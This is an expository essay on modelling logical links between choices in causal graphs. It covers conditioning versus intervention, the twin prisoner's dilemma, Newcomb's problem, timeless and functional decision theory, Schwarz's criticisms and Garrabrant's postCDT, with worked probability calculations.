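# Conditioning on logical links between nodes in causal models of decisions

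## Causal graphs and choices that are linked without causing each other

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In most everyday cases a choice matters only through its effects, but some choices also carry information about things they do not affect. Two people with the same training and habits of thought, working on the same problem in separate rooms, will tend to reach the same answer, though neither answer causes the other. Two runs of one program on the same input will give the same output unless a machine fails. A dependence like this, which holds because of what the computations are, is called a logical link. An agent whose copy will probably do whatever the agent does must decide whether that is a reason to choose one action over another. One way to decide is to include the link in a model of the situation, usually a causal graph, then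 suppose a choice, update the model on it, and see what follows for the other choice.

### Causal graphs, seeing and doing

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct causal influence, and following the arrows never leads from a node back to itself. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that whether an influence counts as direct depends on which variables the modeller has included. If the modeller adds a variable that carries the influence from Y to Z, a chain of two arrows replaces the single arrow between them.

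Each node also has a table, with a probability for each of its values given each combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of the matching entries, one per node:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

This is the factorisation of the graph. A full table for n yes-or-no variables would need 2ⁿ entries, but the factorisation needs only the small local tables. A node without parents has an unconditional probability.

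A garden sprinkler is the stock example in Judea Pearl's *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of his book *Causality* (2009). The season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both influence whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement may be slippery. The season, rain and sprinkler are enough to show the difference between two operations on a graph. Suppose that the season is equally likely to be dry or rainy. The probability that the sprinkler is on is 0.8 in the dry season and 0.2 in the rainy one. The probability of rain on a given day is 0.1 in the dry season and 0.6 in the rainy one.

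Conditioning on a node means updating every probability after learning the node's value. Someone who sees the sprinkler running should raise the probability of the dry season from 0.5 to 0.8, which makes the probability of rain 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. The observation changes the probability of the sprinkler's cause, and through it the probability of rain. Intervening on a node means setting its value from outside. Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, define the result as a new network in which the node has no parents and its table gives the chosen value probability 1. Someone who turns the sprinkler on learns nothing about the season by doing so. The probability of the dry season stays at 0.5, and the probability of rain is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. Pearl writes the intervention as do(sprinkler = on) to distinguish it from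 the observation.

The probabilities alone do not determine what an intervention would do. If we reverse the arrow between season and rain, the new graph can fit the same observed frequencies exactly, but it implies that making it rain would change the season. We therefore need further causal knowledge, including the direction of the arrows and an assumption Pearl calls autonomy, which is that each node and its parents form a separate mechanism that could be altered without altering the others. Autonomy is plausible for sprinklers and weather, but less obviously right for two runs of one program, because someone could tamper with one of the machines but could not change what the program computes on that machine alone.

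### Two coins and a report

The season is a common cause of rain and sprinkler use, so the two are correlated. Once we know the season, learning about one gives no further information about the other. When two variables instead share a common effect, they are uncorrelated until we learn the effect and correlated afterward.

Two people each toss a fair coin in separate rooms. The four outcomes each have probability 1/4, and the result of one coin gives no information about the other. A third person looks at both coins and reports "they match". In the causal graph, each coin has an arrow into the report. The report rules out heads-tails and tails-heads, leaving two heads or two tails, each with probability 1/2. Each coin on its own is still equally likely to be heads or tails, but anyone who has heard the report and sees the first coin also knows the second. The two coins are independent, but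 they become dependent once we condition on their common effect, even though neither coin influences the other.

A report that the coins differ creates the opposite dependence from a report that they match. In *D-separation for applied researchers* (2025), the observer learns the number of heads, and if that number is one, tails on the first coin means heads on the second. A less informative report creates a weaker dependence. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) uses the report "at least one head", which rules out only the case of two tails. The three remaining cases are equally likely, so the second coin is heads with probability 2/3. That probability falls to 1/2 if the first coin shows heads and rises to 1 if it shows tails. An unreliable report can also make the coins dependent. If the observer tells the truth nine times in ten and reports "they match", the second coin agrees with the first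 with probability 0.9, whichever side the first one shows.

Statisticians call a common effect a collider, because arrows meet there, and they usually discuss it as a source of error. *A Mechanism for Entanglement?* (2024) gives an example with two choices instead of two coins. A traveller goes to Damascus or Aleppo, Death independently goes to one or the other, and the traveller survives if they pick different cities. Statistics drawn from survivors would suggest that people are unusually good at avoiding Death, but only because the sample leaves out everyone who met him. Within that sample, we can correctly infer Death's city from the traveller's, but the traveller can't influence where Death goes by choosing a city, just as turning over the first coin after the report would not turn over the second.

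When two choices are linked without causing each other, a causal graph can show their shared computation as a common cause or their agreement as a common effect.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs are symmetric, and the agent's are as follows.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
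| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

The agent gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Yet if both reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In the twin version, the other player reasons as the agent does. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the two players identical source code. The agent knows this, but can find out what the code does in this situation only by deciding. On a physical understanding of causes, the shared code is a common cause, with one arrow to the agent's act and another to the twin's, and both acts have arrows into the payoff.

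Two established theories lead to opposite choices. Both rank acts by expected utility, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities, but they use different probabilities. Evidential decision theory conditions on the act, so it ranks each act by how good it would be to learn that one had chosen it. Causal decision theory intervenes on the act, so that only the act's effects count. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft on an explanatory website, illustrates the contrast with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, then somebody else did, because Kennedy was certainly shot. It does not follow that if Oswald had not shot him, somebody else would have.

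In the causal calculation, the intervention cuts the arrow from the shared code to the agent's act, so the probability q that the twin cooperates is the same whichever act the agent considers. Cooperating is worth 3q, and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting is better by 1 + q, which is positive for every q, so the causal theorist defects even against a perfect copy.

For the evidential calculation, let r be the probability that the twin matches the agent, whichever act the agent chooses. If the agent cooperates, the twin cooperates with probability r and the agent gets 3; otherwise it gets 0. If the agent defects, the twin defects with probability r and the agent gets 1; otherwise it gets 5. So:

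- cooperating is worth 3r + 0 × (1 − r) = 3r;
- defecting is worth 1 × r + 5 × (1 − r) = 5 − 4r.

Cooperating is better when 3r > 5 − 4r, or r > 5/7 (about 0.714). At r = 0.9, the value of cooperating is 2.7 and the value of defecting is 1.4. At r = 0.5, where the agent's act is no evidence about the twin's, the values are 1.5 and 3, so the evidential theorist defects too.

The 5/7 threshold assumes that the twin is equally likely to match the agent whichever act the agent chooses. Two strangers who each cooperate independently 95 per cent of the time match in about 90 per cent of their encounters, well above 5/7, but a stranger who defects should still expect the other to cooperate with probability 0.95. Cooperating therefore has an expected payoff of 2.85, and defecting 4.8. A high rate of agreement is not by itself evidence of a link; the choice depends on how much the probability of the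 twin's act shifts with the agent's. In general, if the twin cooperates with probability a given that the agent cooperates and b given that the agent defects, cooperation has the higher expected payoff only when 3a > 1 + 4b.

The two theories also call for different data. An evidential theorist can estimate r by observing pairs of twins choose, but the causal quantity requires an experiment that assigns acts to agents at random, as MacDermott and colleagues note. If an experimenter tossed a coin to decide whether one twin in each pair cooperated or defected, the other twin's choice would be unaffected, and a link that looked nearly perfect in the observational study would disappear. The causal theorist says that only the experiment isolates what an act does. The evidential theorist can answer that this agent's act will come from the same code as the twin's, not from a coin toss.

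### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with a predictor in place of the twin. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. The predictor, who has been right in 99 per cent of past cases, has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise, she has left it empty.

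Conditioning favours taking only the opaque box, which is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Intervening favours taking both, since the act cannot alter what is already in the opaque box and the second box adds $1,000 either way. With these sums, conditioning favours one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time for each choice. This threshold is far lower than in the twin dilemma because $1,000 is small next to a million, while the step from 3 to 5 is large.

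Those who take one box point out that they tend to get rich. Causal theorists reply that the predictor has chosen to reward a certain kind of person, and that by the time of choosing, leaving $1,000 behind only makes that person poorer. They accuse the evidential theorist of managing the news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* states the principle behind this charge, which is that a good decision aims at a good outcome and not at signs of one.

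The objection is stronger in the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) discuss alongside Newcomb's problem in *Functional Decision Theory*. A lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99 per cent of the time, gives them lung cancer. Smoking itself is harmless and pleasant. An agent who conditions on her choice will abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. This seems plainly wrong, since abstaining wouldn't protect her from cancer. Evidential decision theorists can reply with the tickle defence, which holds that an agent who already feels the craving has learned from it whatever the act could teach her about the lesion, so she may as well smoke. But as Yudkowsky and Soares observe, the version of the theory that recommends smoking for this reason also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

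Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem look alike on a physical causal graph. In each, a background condition has one arrow to the act and another to the outcome the agent cares about (a full box or cancer). Neither conditioning nor intervening on the act can treat the problems differently unless the model contains something more. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the problems by noting that the predictor works out what the agent will decide, while the lesion does not. A graph of physical events cannot represent this difference because it concerns computations.

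### An agent with one real output

To model a link between computations, an agent needs probabilities for their results. Ordinary probability theory is awkward for this because its axioms give every logical truth probability 1 and every contradiction probability 0. Yet a person who has not added 6288 and 1048 is unsure of the sum, although it follows from arithmetic she already knows. Logical uncertainty is this uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not yet computed. Evidence can reduce it, as it does other uncertainty. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators, far apart, working on this same sum. Someone who sees 7336 on the first can be fairly sure that the second shows the same number, barring a hardware fault.

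The twin who knows the shared source code is in the same position regarding her own act. She has every physical fact about it but has not finished computing it. Until she does, she can give both acts a positive probability, condition on each, and compare 3r with 5 − 4r.

Suppose, however, that the code is deterministic and outputs "defect" on this input. It is then logically impossible for the code to output anything else on that input. To have grounds for defecting, the agent still has to compare it with cooperating, which means assigning a value to something the code does not do. Conditioning on cooperation requires dividing by its probability, and once the agent is certain that she will defect, the calculation becomes 0/0. Yudkowsky and Soares write the evidential rule so that it skips acts of probability zero. They show that an evidential agent who starts out certain that she will take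 both boxes then does so, because she has nothing to compare that with, and one who starts out certain that she will take a single box takes a single box. Each agent's prior belief proves correct, and neither choice depends on what the boxes contain. In the twin dilemma, an agent certain of her own defection would defect even at r = 1.

Intervening on the physical act avoids the division by zero, because it replaces the act's probability instead of dividing by it. But it also cuts the link to the twin, which the model was meant to capture. The remaining option is to suppose that the computation had a different output and let both choices follow. The agent is then supposing something contradictory, as if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336, and has to say what else would be true in that case. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of their own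 theory. They regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. The comparison is fair for an agent who is still deliberating. It helps less with an agent who can already foresee her answer, because mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture is true.

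## A shared computation drawn as a common cause

The oldest way to encode a logical link is to add a logical node to the causal graph. The node represents the output of an abstract computation, and it is a parent of every physical event that runs or predicts that computation. An agent can then suppose that her computation had a different output and let everything that depends on it change too. In the twin dilemma, both acts descend from one logical node, and the agent compares cooperating with defecting by setting that node instead of her own act.

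### Why the physical causes are not enough

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, argues that a graph of physical events is incomplete. In his example, two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected both transistor by transistor and trusts them to work. She has not done the multiplication, but she knows that the answer is either 669186 or 669168 and gives each a probability of 1/2.

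Once the observer knows the complete state of both calculators, any physical cause they share, such as the factory that built them, gives no further information about the displays, and the graph implies that the displays are independent. The probability that Mongolia shows 669186 while Neptune shows 669168 would then be 1/4, so a ticket paying $100 in that event would be worth $25, but Yudkowsky points out that the observer would not pay ten cents for it.

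Suppose instead that people on each planet open an envelope containing the same number and add the roll of a local die to it. The two sums are correlated, but for an observer who has already seen the number, one sum carries no information about the other. Full knowledge of the physical causes removes this correlation but not the one between the calculators, because in their case the observer still has not worked out what the causes imply.

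Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a node for the product of 678 and 987, with an arrow into each display. Nobody can observe this node directly, but any working calculator shows its value. Once that value is known, the remaining uncertainties about the two displays, such as whether radiation has struck one of them, are independent again. The arrows mean only that uncertainty about a computation behaves like uncertainty about a common cause. Yudkowsky does not claim that the product exists somewhere and acts on the machines.

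### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky then treats the agent's choice as another output of this kind. His example is Andy, whose mind runs on a computer. At seven, experimenters make an exact copy of Andy and put the copy through Newcomb's problem. They place the million in the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. At eight, Andy makes his own choice. Andy's state at seven is a physical common cause of both choices, but someone who knew that state completely would still expect the choices to match without knowing what they will be. The graph therefore needs a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with one arrow to the copy's choice and another to Andy's.

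The timeless decision procedure runs through the possible values of this node:

1. If the output is "one box", the copy takes one box, the experimenters fill it, and Andy gets $1,000,000.
2. If the output is "both boxes", the copy takes both, the experimenters leave the opaque box empty, and Andy gets $1,000.
3. The procedure returns the output with the higher expected payoff, here "one box".

The computation that makes this comparison is the same one that the node represents, so its answer appears in both places.

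Yudkowsky describes the procedure as conditioning on the output, and later authors as intervening on it. In Andy's graph the two operations give the same result because the logical node has no parents, so an intervention has no arrows to cut and conditioning gives no information about a cause. But it matters a great deal whether the agent conditions on the logical node or on the physical act.

A variant of the smoking lesion problem shows why. A gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which gives some protection. Among carriers, 89 per cent of chewers and 99 per cent of abstainers die. Among non-carriers, 8 per cent of chewers and 11 per cent of abstainers die. Chewing is evidence of the gene, so an agent who conditions on the act will abstain, even though gum would help her whether or not she has the gene.

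Yudkowsky first asks how the correlation could persist once these figures were published, since a population of causal decision theorists would all start chewing and chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene. He therefore imagines that the gene determines which decision procedure a person runs. People without it condition on their acts and avoid gum, while carriers run a different procedure. Each procedure's output has a logical node with an arrow to the choice, and the gene selects which output a person acts on. The gene has no arrow to either output, because it can change which computation someone runs but not what that computation returns. If the carriers' procedure returned "abstain", the probability of the gene would stay the same and a carrier's risk would rise from 89 to 99 per cent, so the procedure returns "chew".

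Drawing the shared computation as a common cause gives the intuitive answer in both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem. Unlike a purely physical graph, it distinguishes the predictor, which descends from the computation, from the gene, which does not. But the modeller creates this distinction by choosing where to draw the arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares support the choice with a thought experiment about binding promises. Before the predictor examines her, a causal decision theorist would bind herself to take one box, since the promise would cause the predictor to fill it. She would not bind herself to avoid smoking, because that promise would have no effect on her cancer. The test therefore uses ordinary causation to distinguish predictors from lesions. It is less helpful with a twin who already exists, because a promise made after the copying binds only the twin who makes it.

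### Intervening on the decision rule

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed later, keeps the logical node and treats it as the value of a mathematical function. The agent asks what would follow if the function she implements returned a given act on her present input. Two systems with different designs can compute the same function, and a predictor with an accurate mental model of the agent also counts as computing her function. Levinstein and Soares stress in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that all these implementations return the same result, both in fact and under the agent's supposition.

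MacDermott and colleagues restate the theory with mechanised causal graphs. They give each ordinary variable an extra parent, its mechanism, whose value fixes the variable's table of probabilities given its other parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, which settles what she does on each observation. Write D for the decision, R for the rule, U for the payoff and Obs for what the agent has observed. Three theories then differ in the quantity they maximise:

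- **E[U | D = d, Obs = o]**: evidential decision theory conditions on the decision.
- **E[U | do(D = d), Obs = o]**: causal decision theory intervenes on the decision.
- **E[U | do(R = r)]**: functional decision theory intervenes on the decision rule.

The third formula also leaves out the observation. This can change the verdict in some problems, but not in the twin dilemma or the standard Newcomb's problem, where the graph contains no observation.

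In Newcomb's problem, R has one arrow to the decision D and another to the mechanism behind the prediction. Conditioning on D gives information about R, and through R about the prediction. Intervening on D cuts the arrow from R to D, so the prediction does not change. Intervening on R changes both the decision and the prediction.

The twin dilemma is harder because "intervening on the rule" can mean two things. On the physical reading, the shared source code is a common cause of both twins' rules, and an intervention changes the compiled program only on the agent's machine. The twin's probability of cooperating stays the same, so the agent defects, as in the earlier causal calculation. On the logical reading, an intervention changes how the source code compiles everywhere. The agent's rule then has an arrow to the twin's rule. Cooperation is worth 3 and defection is worth 1, so the agent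 cooperates.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes a practical situation that fits each reading. A programmer who can alter one agent after the copying but before the game should make it defect, while one writing the algorithm for an agent that will face its own copy should make it cooperate. The deliberating agent is in neither position exactly, because she lacks the first programmer's separate access to her own machine and her code has already been written. Much of the disagreement between causal and functional decision theorists is about which programmer she should reason like.

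The verdicts of MacDermott and colleagues show how much of the work the logical reading does.

| Operation | Graph | Newcomb's problem | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the decision | Either | One box | Cooperate |
| Intervene on the decision | Physical | Both boxes | Defect |
| Intervene on the rule | Physical | One box | Defect |
| Intervene on the rule | Logical | One box | Cooperate |

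Choosing a rule instead of an act is enough to handle Newcomb's problem, because the predictor responds to the agent's physical rule. In the twin case, an intervention affects the twin only in the logical graph, but conditioning on the agent's act changes the probability of the twin's act in either graph, because the agent's act is evidence about the code they share.

Conditioning has the advantage that observation can supply the probabilities it needs. Experiments can supply the effects of physical interventions, but MacDermott and colleagues know of no procedure, even in principle, that would yield the probabilities needed for logical interventions. They suggest that conditioning on the rule, but not on observations, is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory. In their view, the two seem to give different answers only on problems that some philosophers consider badly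 defined, such as the smoking lesion.

### Spohn's intention nodes

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn also argued for taking one box by adding a node above the act, but his node is physical. The usual decision model begins with the act. His "reflexive" model, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012), also represents the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause it. If the predictor responds to those causes, the agent's intention can influence both the act and the prediction. A causal decision theorist who evaluates intentions can therefore take one box without supposing anything impossible.

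Yudkowsky and Soares list Spohn among the forerunners of functional decision theory, and MacDermott and colleagues see some similarity between his proposal and a version of that theory that keeps the agent's observations. The two are most alike in Newcomb's problem. Even there, Spohn's proposal requires a cause that exists before the prediction, such as a standing disposition, because an intention that forms only afterwards cannot cause the prediction.

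Intention nodes and logical nodes give different results when the other player is a twin. An intention is an event in one person's head, and one twin's forming it does not cause the other to form it. Setting one twin's intention gives defection, as in the table's third row. One could treat both twins' intentions as a single variable, but that variable would be a logical node. For two-player games, Spohn uses a separate idea, the dependency equilibrium, which allows each player's act to depend probabilistically on the other's.

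### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He accepts that their paper makes a significant point, but he doubts that anyone can carry out the supposition at its centre. When mathematicians reason from a false assumption, such as that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows and stop when they reach a contradiction. By that standard, if the function in fact returns "one box", supposing that it returns "both boxes" implies that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square. The theory needs some way to accept the first consequence and block the others.

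Schwarz adds that the resulting numbers may not be probabilities. An agent who supposes a different output presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails the actual output. She therefore gives probability 1 to the arithmetic but less than 1 to a statement that follows from it. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, another essay, introduces the notation P(S † A) for the quantity the theory needs, the probability of S if the agent's algorithm were to output A. It refers to the same argument that no probability function can supply this quantity.

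The best reply comes from Yudkowsky's earlier paper. An agent who is still deliberating does not know which outputs are impossible, so she can spread her probability over all of them, as she does over two candidate answers to 678 × 987. A causal decision theorist who holds an exact copy's choice fixed while varying her own, however, imagines one computation giving two results, which she already knows is impossible. Like the comparison with unproved conjectures, the reply works only while the agent is uncertain. It also does not fully remove the incoherence, because her uncertainty still violates the ordinary axioms of probability.

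Schwarz rejects the countercharge. He says that when a causal decision theorist considers taking one box, she considers a case in which her own decision function outputs "one box". She can imagine that she runs a different function from the one her copy runs, which is false but not contradictory. He asks why functional decision theorists don't use a similarly modest supposition, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". *Contaminated Worlds Theory* quotes a passage that gives their reason. If the agent merely imagines that she implements a different function, everyone who predicted the old function still makes the old prediction. She must instead imagine that they all predict as if the old function had behaved differently, which is the impossible supposition again.

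This answer is convincing for an agent who intervenes, but the problem does not arise for an agent who conditions. She can learn that she is a one-boxing kind of agent and treat this as evidence that the predictor foresaw it.

Schwarz also asks whether the function would still return the same acts in other problems if it returned a different act in this one. If not, the theory could recommend an act here because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere. A modeller can avoid this by giving each input its own logical node, but must then specify which of those nodes depend on one another.

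Schwarz also gives cases in which he finds the theory's recommendations absurd. In Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He prefers a miserable existence to none, so the theory recommends having children. A commenter replied that the case cannot arise if the link between the father's and son's choices is perfect, because each ancestor needs the same reason to have children and the regress never ends. Schwarz answered that he meant the link to be imperfect, which removes the contradiction but leaves the odd recommendation.

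If the theory is wrong about Procreation, its mistake is to ignore the man's knowledge that he exists. The same applies to Schwarz's blackmail victim, who has already received a threat but refuses to pay $1 to avoid ruin because people who refuse rarely receive threats. A version of the theory that set the logical node but conditioned on observations would recommend remaining childless and paying the blackmailer. These two cases therefore count against ignoring observations more than against the shared node.

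Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their agents do better than others, but Schwarz disputes how they measure this. He argues that functional agents may do better across a population because they receive fewer threats, but that among people who have been threatened, those who pay do better. He adds that an engineer could get agents to cooperate by changing what they care about. If an agent valued her twin's payoff as much as her own, the totals in the twin dilemma would be 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when one defects and 2 for mutual defection. Cooperating would then be better whatever the twin did, even without a logical link between them. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and Schwarz considers that the correct choice.

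### Similar procedures and mutual prediction

The encoding is at its clearest when both players run one computation and know it. It can also handle uncertainty about whether they do. Yudkowsky adds a "gating" variable that selects which computation the other party runs. In the twin dilemma, let g be the probability that the other player runs the agent's computation, and let c be the probability that she cooperates if she runs some unrelated one. Setting the logical node then gives:

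- cooperating is worth 3g + 3c(1 − g);
- defecting is worth g + (1 + 4c)(1 − g).

Cooperating is better when 2g > (1 + c)(1 − g). If c is 1/2, the agent should cooperate when g is above 3/7, or about 0.43. When g is 3/7, the players match with probability 3/7 + 1/2 × 4/7 = 5/7, which is the same threshold we get by conditioning on the act.

A gate is suitable when the other player runs either the same computation or an unrelated one, but computations are often similar without being identical. Yudkowsky imagines a predictor who simulates Andy in rooms painted every colour but green, while the real Andy sits in a green room. Strictly speaking, the different inputs make these different computations, yet the colour should rarely affect the choice. Two computations could share a node if one could prove that they always agree. When they only probably agree, giving them separate, unconnected nodes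 is plainly wrong, because the model would then treat them as independent.

Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction, with some probability of error. He argues for this direction because changing Andy's computation would change the prediction, but not vice versa. He calls the reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and thinks causal graphs are poorly suited to uncertainty about related mathematical statements. In a chain of implications from A to D, knowing A settles D at once, whereas in a chain of physical causes it usually leaves some doubt about D that knowing a later link would remove.

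The rule for choosing an arrow's direction fails when two agents predict each other. Changing either agent's computation would change the other's prediction, and perhaps the other's act, so the rule gives arrows in both directions, forming a cycle that a causal graph cannot contain. MacDermott and colleagues meet a simpler cycle when a predictor shows the agent its prediction before she chooses. They remove it by making the prediction depend on her decision rule, which specifies how she would respond to each prediction. For twins, they draw the graph from one agent's point of view, with an arrow from her decision rule to her twin's, and mention mutual causation as an alternative. From the twin's point of view, the arrow would point the other way. Exact copies can avoid this conflict by sharing one parent node, but agents who are only similar and model each other have no obvious node to share.

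### Reading the direction of logical arrows

Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that there was not yet a satisfactory theory of what would happen if an agent took an action it does not actually take. Levinstein and Soares later acknowledged that a full statement of functional decision theory would need such a theory for logical facts, and an account of when two algorithms are similar. *Operationalizing FDT*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a partial method for building the graph. The modeller guesses how the relevant logical facts depend on one another, checks whether the agent's probabilities satisfy the conditional independences implied by that guess, and revises the graph until they do.

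Independences can indicate the direction of arrows because a common effect leaves a recognisable pattern, as in the example of the two coins and the report. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.8 to her algorithm taking one box, and 0.1 to a bug in the predictor's program that reverses its answer. The bug is independent of her algorithm's output but not of the prediction, since the predictor forecasts one box with probability 0.8 if there is no bug and 0.2 if there is. The simplest graph that fits has arrows from the output and the bug into the prediction. If the prediction and the bug were both causes of the output, they would be independent of each other.

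The pattern vanishes when the probability of one-boxing is exactly 0.5. The bug is then independent of both the prediction and the output, and the arrow between those two could point either way. More generally, different graphs can imply the same independences but different effects of interventions. The essay's answer is that real situations contain many other facts, some of which will probably settle the arrow's direction.

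A more basic obstacle is that the agent may know too much. A fact with probability 1 is independent of every other fact, because no further information can change its probability. An agent who has already proved what her algorithm does, and has seen the prediction, would find no dependence between them and therefore no arrow. She has to forget both facts before she can see how they are related. The essay considers three ways around this:

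- The agent could return her model of the world to an earlier state, or erase the arguments that led her to the facts.
- She could use a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and that no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit. Its probabilities at an earlier step would serve as the state of ignorance.
- She could avoid forgetting by comparing arguments. Two facts would count as dependent if the shortest argument for both together is shorter than the shortest separate arguments combined.

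The third option needs no artificial ignorance, but commenters pointed out that its measure captures only positive dependence. A proof of one fact never makes another harder to prove, so the measure alone would not show that one fact makes another less likely.

Once she has a graph, the agent must still decide whether to cut the arrows into her logical node. In Andy's case there were none, but a logical fact can have other logical facts as parents, and then conditioning and intervening again give different results. In the essay's example, an agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money has no influence on her death. If she conditions on burning it, she concludes that she will live, so she burns it. If she cuts the incoming arrows first, she concludes that burning it would only make her $10 poorer. The essay leaves open which operation is right,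 and it still relies on intuition for the first draft of the graph.

When two agents predict each other, the independences may not favour either direction for an arrow between their choices. If the agents are alike, every fact about one has a counterpart for the other. For example, each agent's model of the other might contain a bug. Any evidence for an arrow from one agent's choice to the other's therefore supports the reverse arrow equally well.

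## Agreement or disagreement drawn as a common effect

When two agents model each other, an arrow between their choices has to point one way, although nothing about the agents favours either direction. A causal graph can avoid this problem by drawing an arrow from each choice to a third node, which is 1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ. The agent then takes this node's value as given, as if someone had observed it, which is called post-selection. The choices become linked only after this step, just as two coins become linked once someone reports that they match.

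Scott Garrabrant (2016) built a decision theory on such nodes in *postCDT*, a post dated 6 November (GreaterWrong, 2016). The name combines "post-selection" with CDT, the usual abbreviation for causal decision theory. Garrabrant introduced it as a minor idea and not a concrete proposal, because he had no advice on which graph an agent should use.

### The postCDT procedure

The idea comes from inferring graphs from data, where one looks for the graph that describes a set of dependent variables with the fewest numbers. Adding a hidden common cause sometimes makes the graph simpler. Garrabrant points out that adding a hidden common effect with a fixed value can make it simpler still.

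He gives no example, but four people at a round table can serve as one. Each says yes or no and tends to match only their two neighbours. With an agreement node for each neighbouring pair, the description takes 8 numbers: a probability of "yes" for each person and an error rate for each node. An ordinary causal graph of the four answers takes 11. It also needs an arrow between two people who sit opposite each other, although they tend to match only through the people between them.

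Garrabrant finds the resulting picture philosophically odd. In nature, such a node would appear to be an effect of other variables and yet always take the same value.

One might accept the oddity because an agreement node treats both players in the twin dilemma alike. If both players use the same ordinary causal graph, at least one player's act has no effect on the other's, so that player has no causal reason to cooperate. A logical node above both acts helps only if both players are deciding for exactly the same node, and Garrabrant notes that this is not true of two different agents who predict each other.

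A post-selected graph is a causal graph together with a list of some of its nodes and a fixed value for each node on the list. PostCDT uses it as follows:

1. Cut all the arrows into the agent's act.
2. Set the act to one of the options.
3. Condition on every post-selected node having its fixed value.
4. Work out the expected utility.
5. Do the same for the other options and choose the best.

Let A be the agent's act, B the twin's act and M the agreement node. In the twin dilemma, postCDT maximises E[U | do(A = a), M = 1]. Causal decision theory has the same first two steps but would not then condition on M = 1. Evidential decision theory, given the same graph and M = 1, would condition on A = a without cutting any arrows into A. If the act has no parents, as in Garrabrant's version of the twin dilemma, there are no arrows to cut, so postCDT and the evidential calculation give the same answer.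 They can differ only when something the agent has not observed influences her act.

### The twin dilemma with an unreliable link

Garrabrant allows the agreement node to be only approximately accurate but doesn't put numbers to it. Let e be its error rate, so that M is 1 with probability 1 − e when the acts match and with probability e when they differ. Let q be the probability that the twin cooperates before post-selection. After post-selection on M = 1, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the twin cooperates:

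- if the agent cooperates, q(1 − e) / [q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e];
- if the agent defects, qe / [qe + (1 − q)(1 − e)].

The agent's cooperation multiplies the odds that the twin cooperates by (1 − e)/e, and her defection divides them by the same factor. At e = 0.05, the factor is 19.

When q = 0.5, the two probabilities are 1 − e and e. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 3(1 − e) and defecting is worth 5e + (1 − e) = 1 + 4e. Cooperating is better when e is below 2/7, which means the probability of matching is above 5/7, the same threshold as before.

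The result changes if the agent starts out nearly sure of what the twin will do. Suppose that q = 0.01 and e = 0.05. If the agent cooperates, the odds that the twin does too rise from 1 : 99 to 19 : 99, a probability of 0.16. Cooperating is then worth 0.48 and defecting is worth 1.00, so the agent defects even though the link's error rate is only 5 per cent. If the agent cooperates and M = 1, either the twin cooperates as well, which had a prior probability of 1 per cent, or the node is in error, which happens in 5 per cent of mismatches. An error is the more likely explanation. For the agent to cooperate at this q, the error rate would have to be below about 2 per cent.

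She also defects if she is nearly sure that the twin will cooperate. At q = 0.99 and e = 0.05, her defecting lowers the twin's probability of cooperating only to 0.84, so cooperating is worth 3.00 and defecting 4.36. At this error rate, she cooperates only when q is between about 0.026 and 0.95. If the node is perfectly reliable, she cooperates for any q strictly between 0 and 1.

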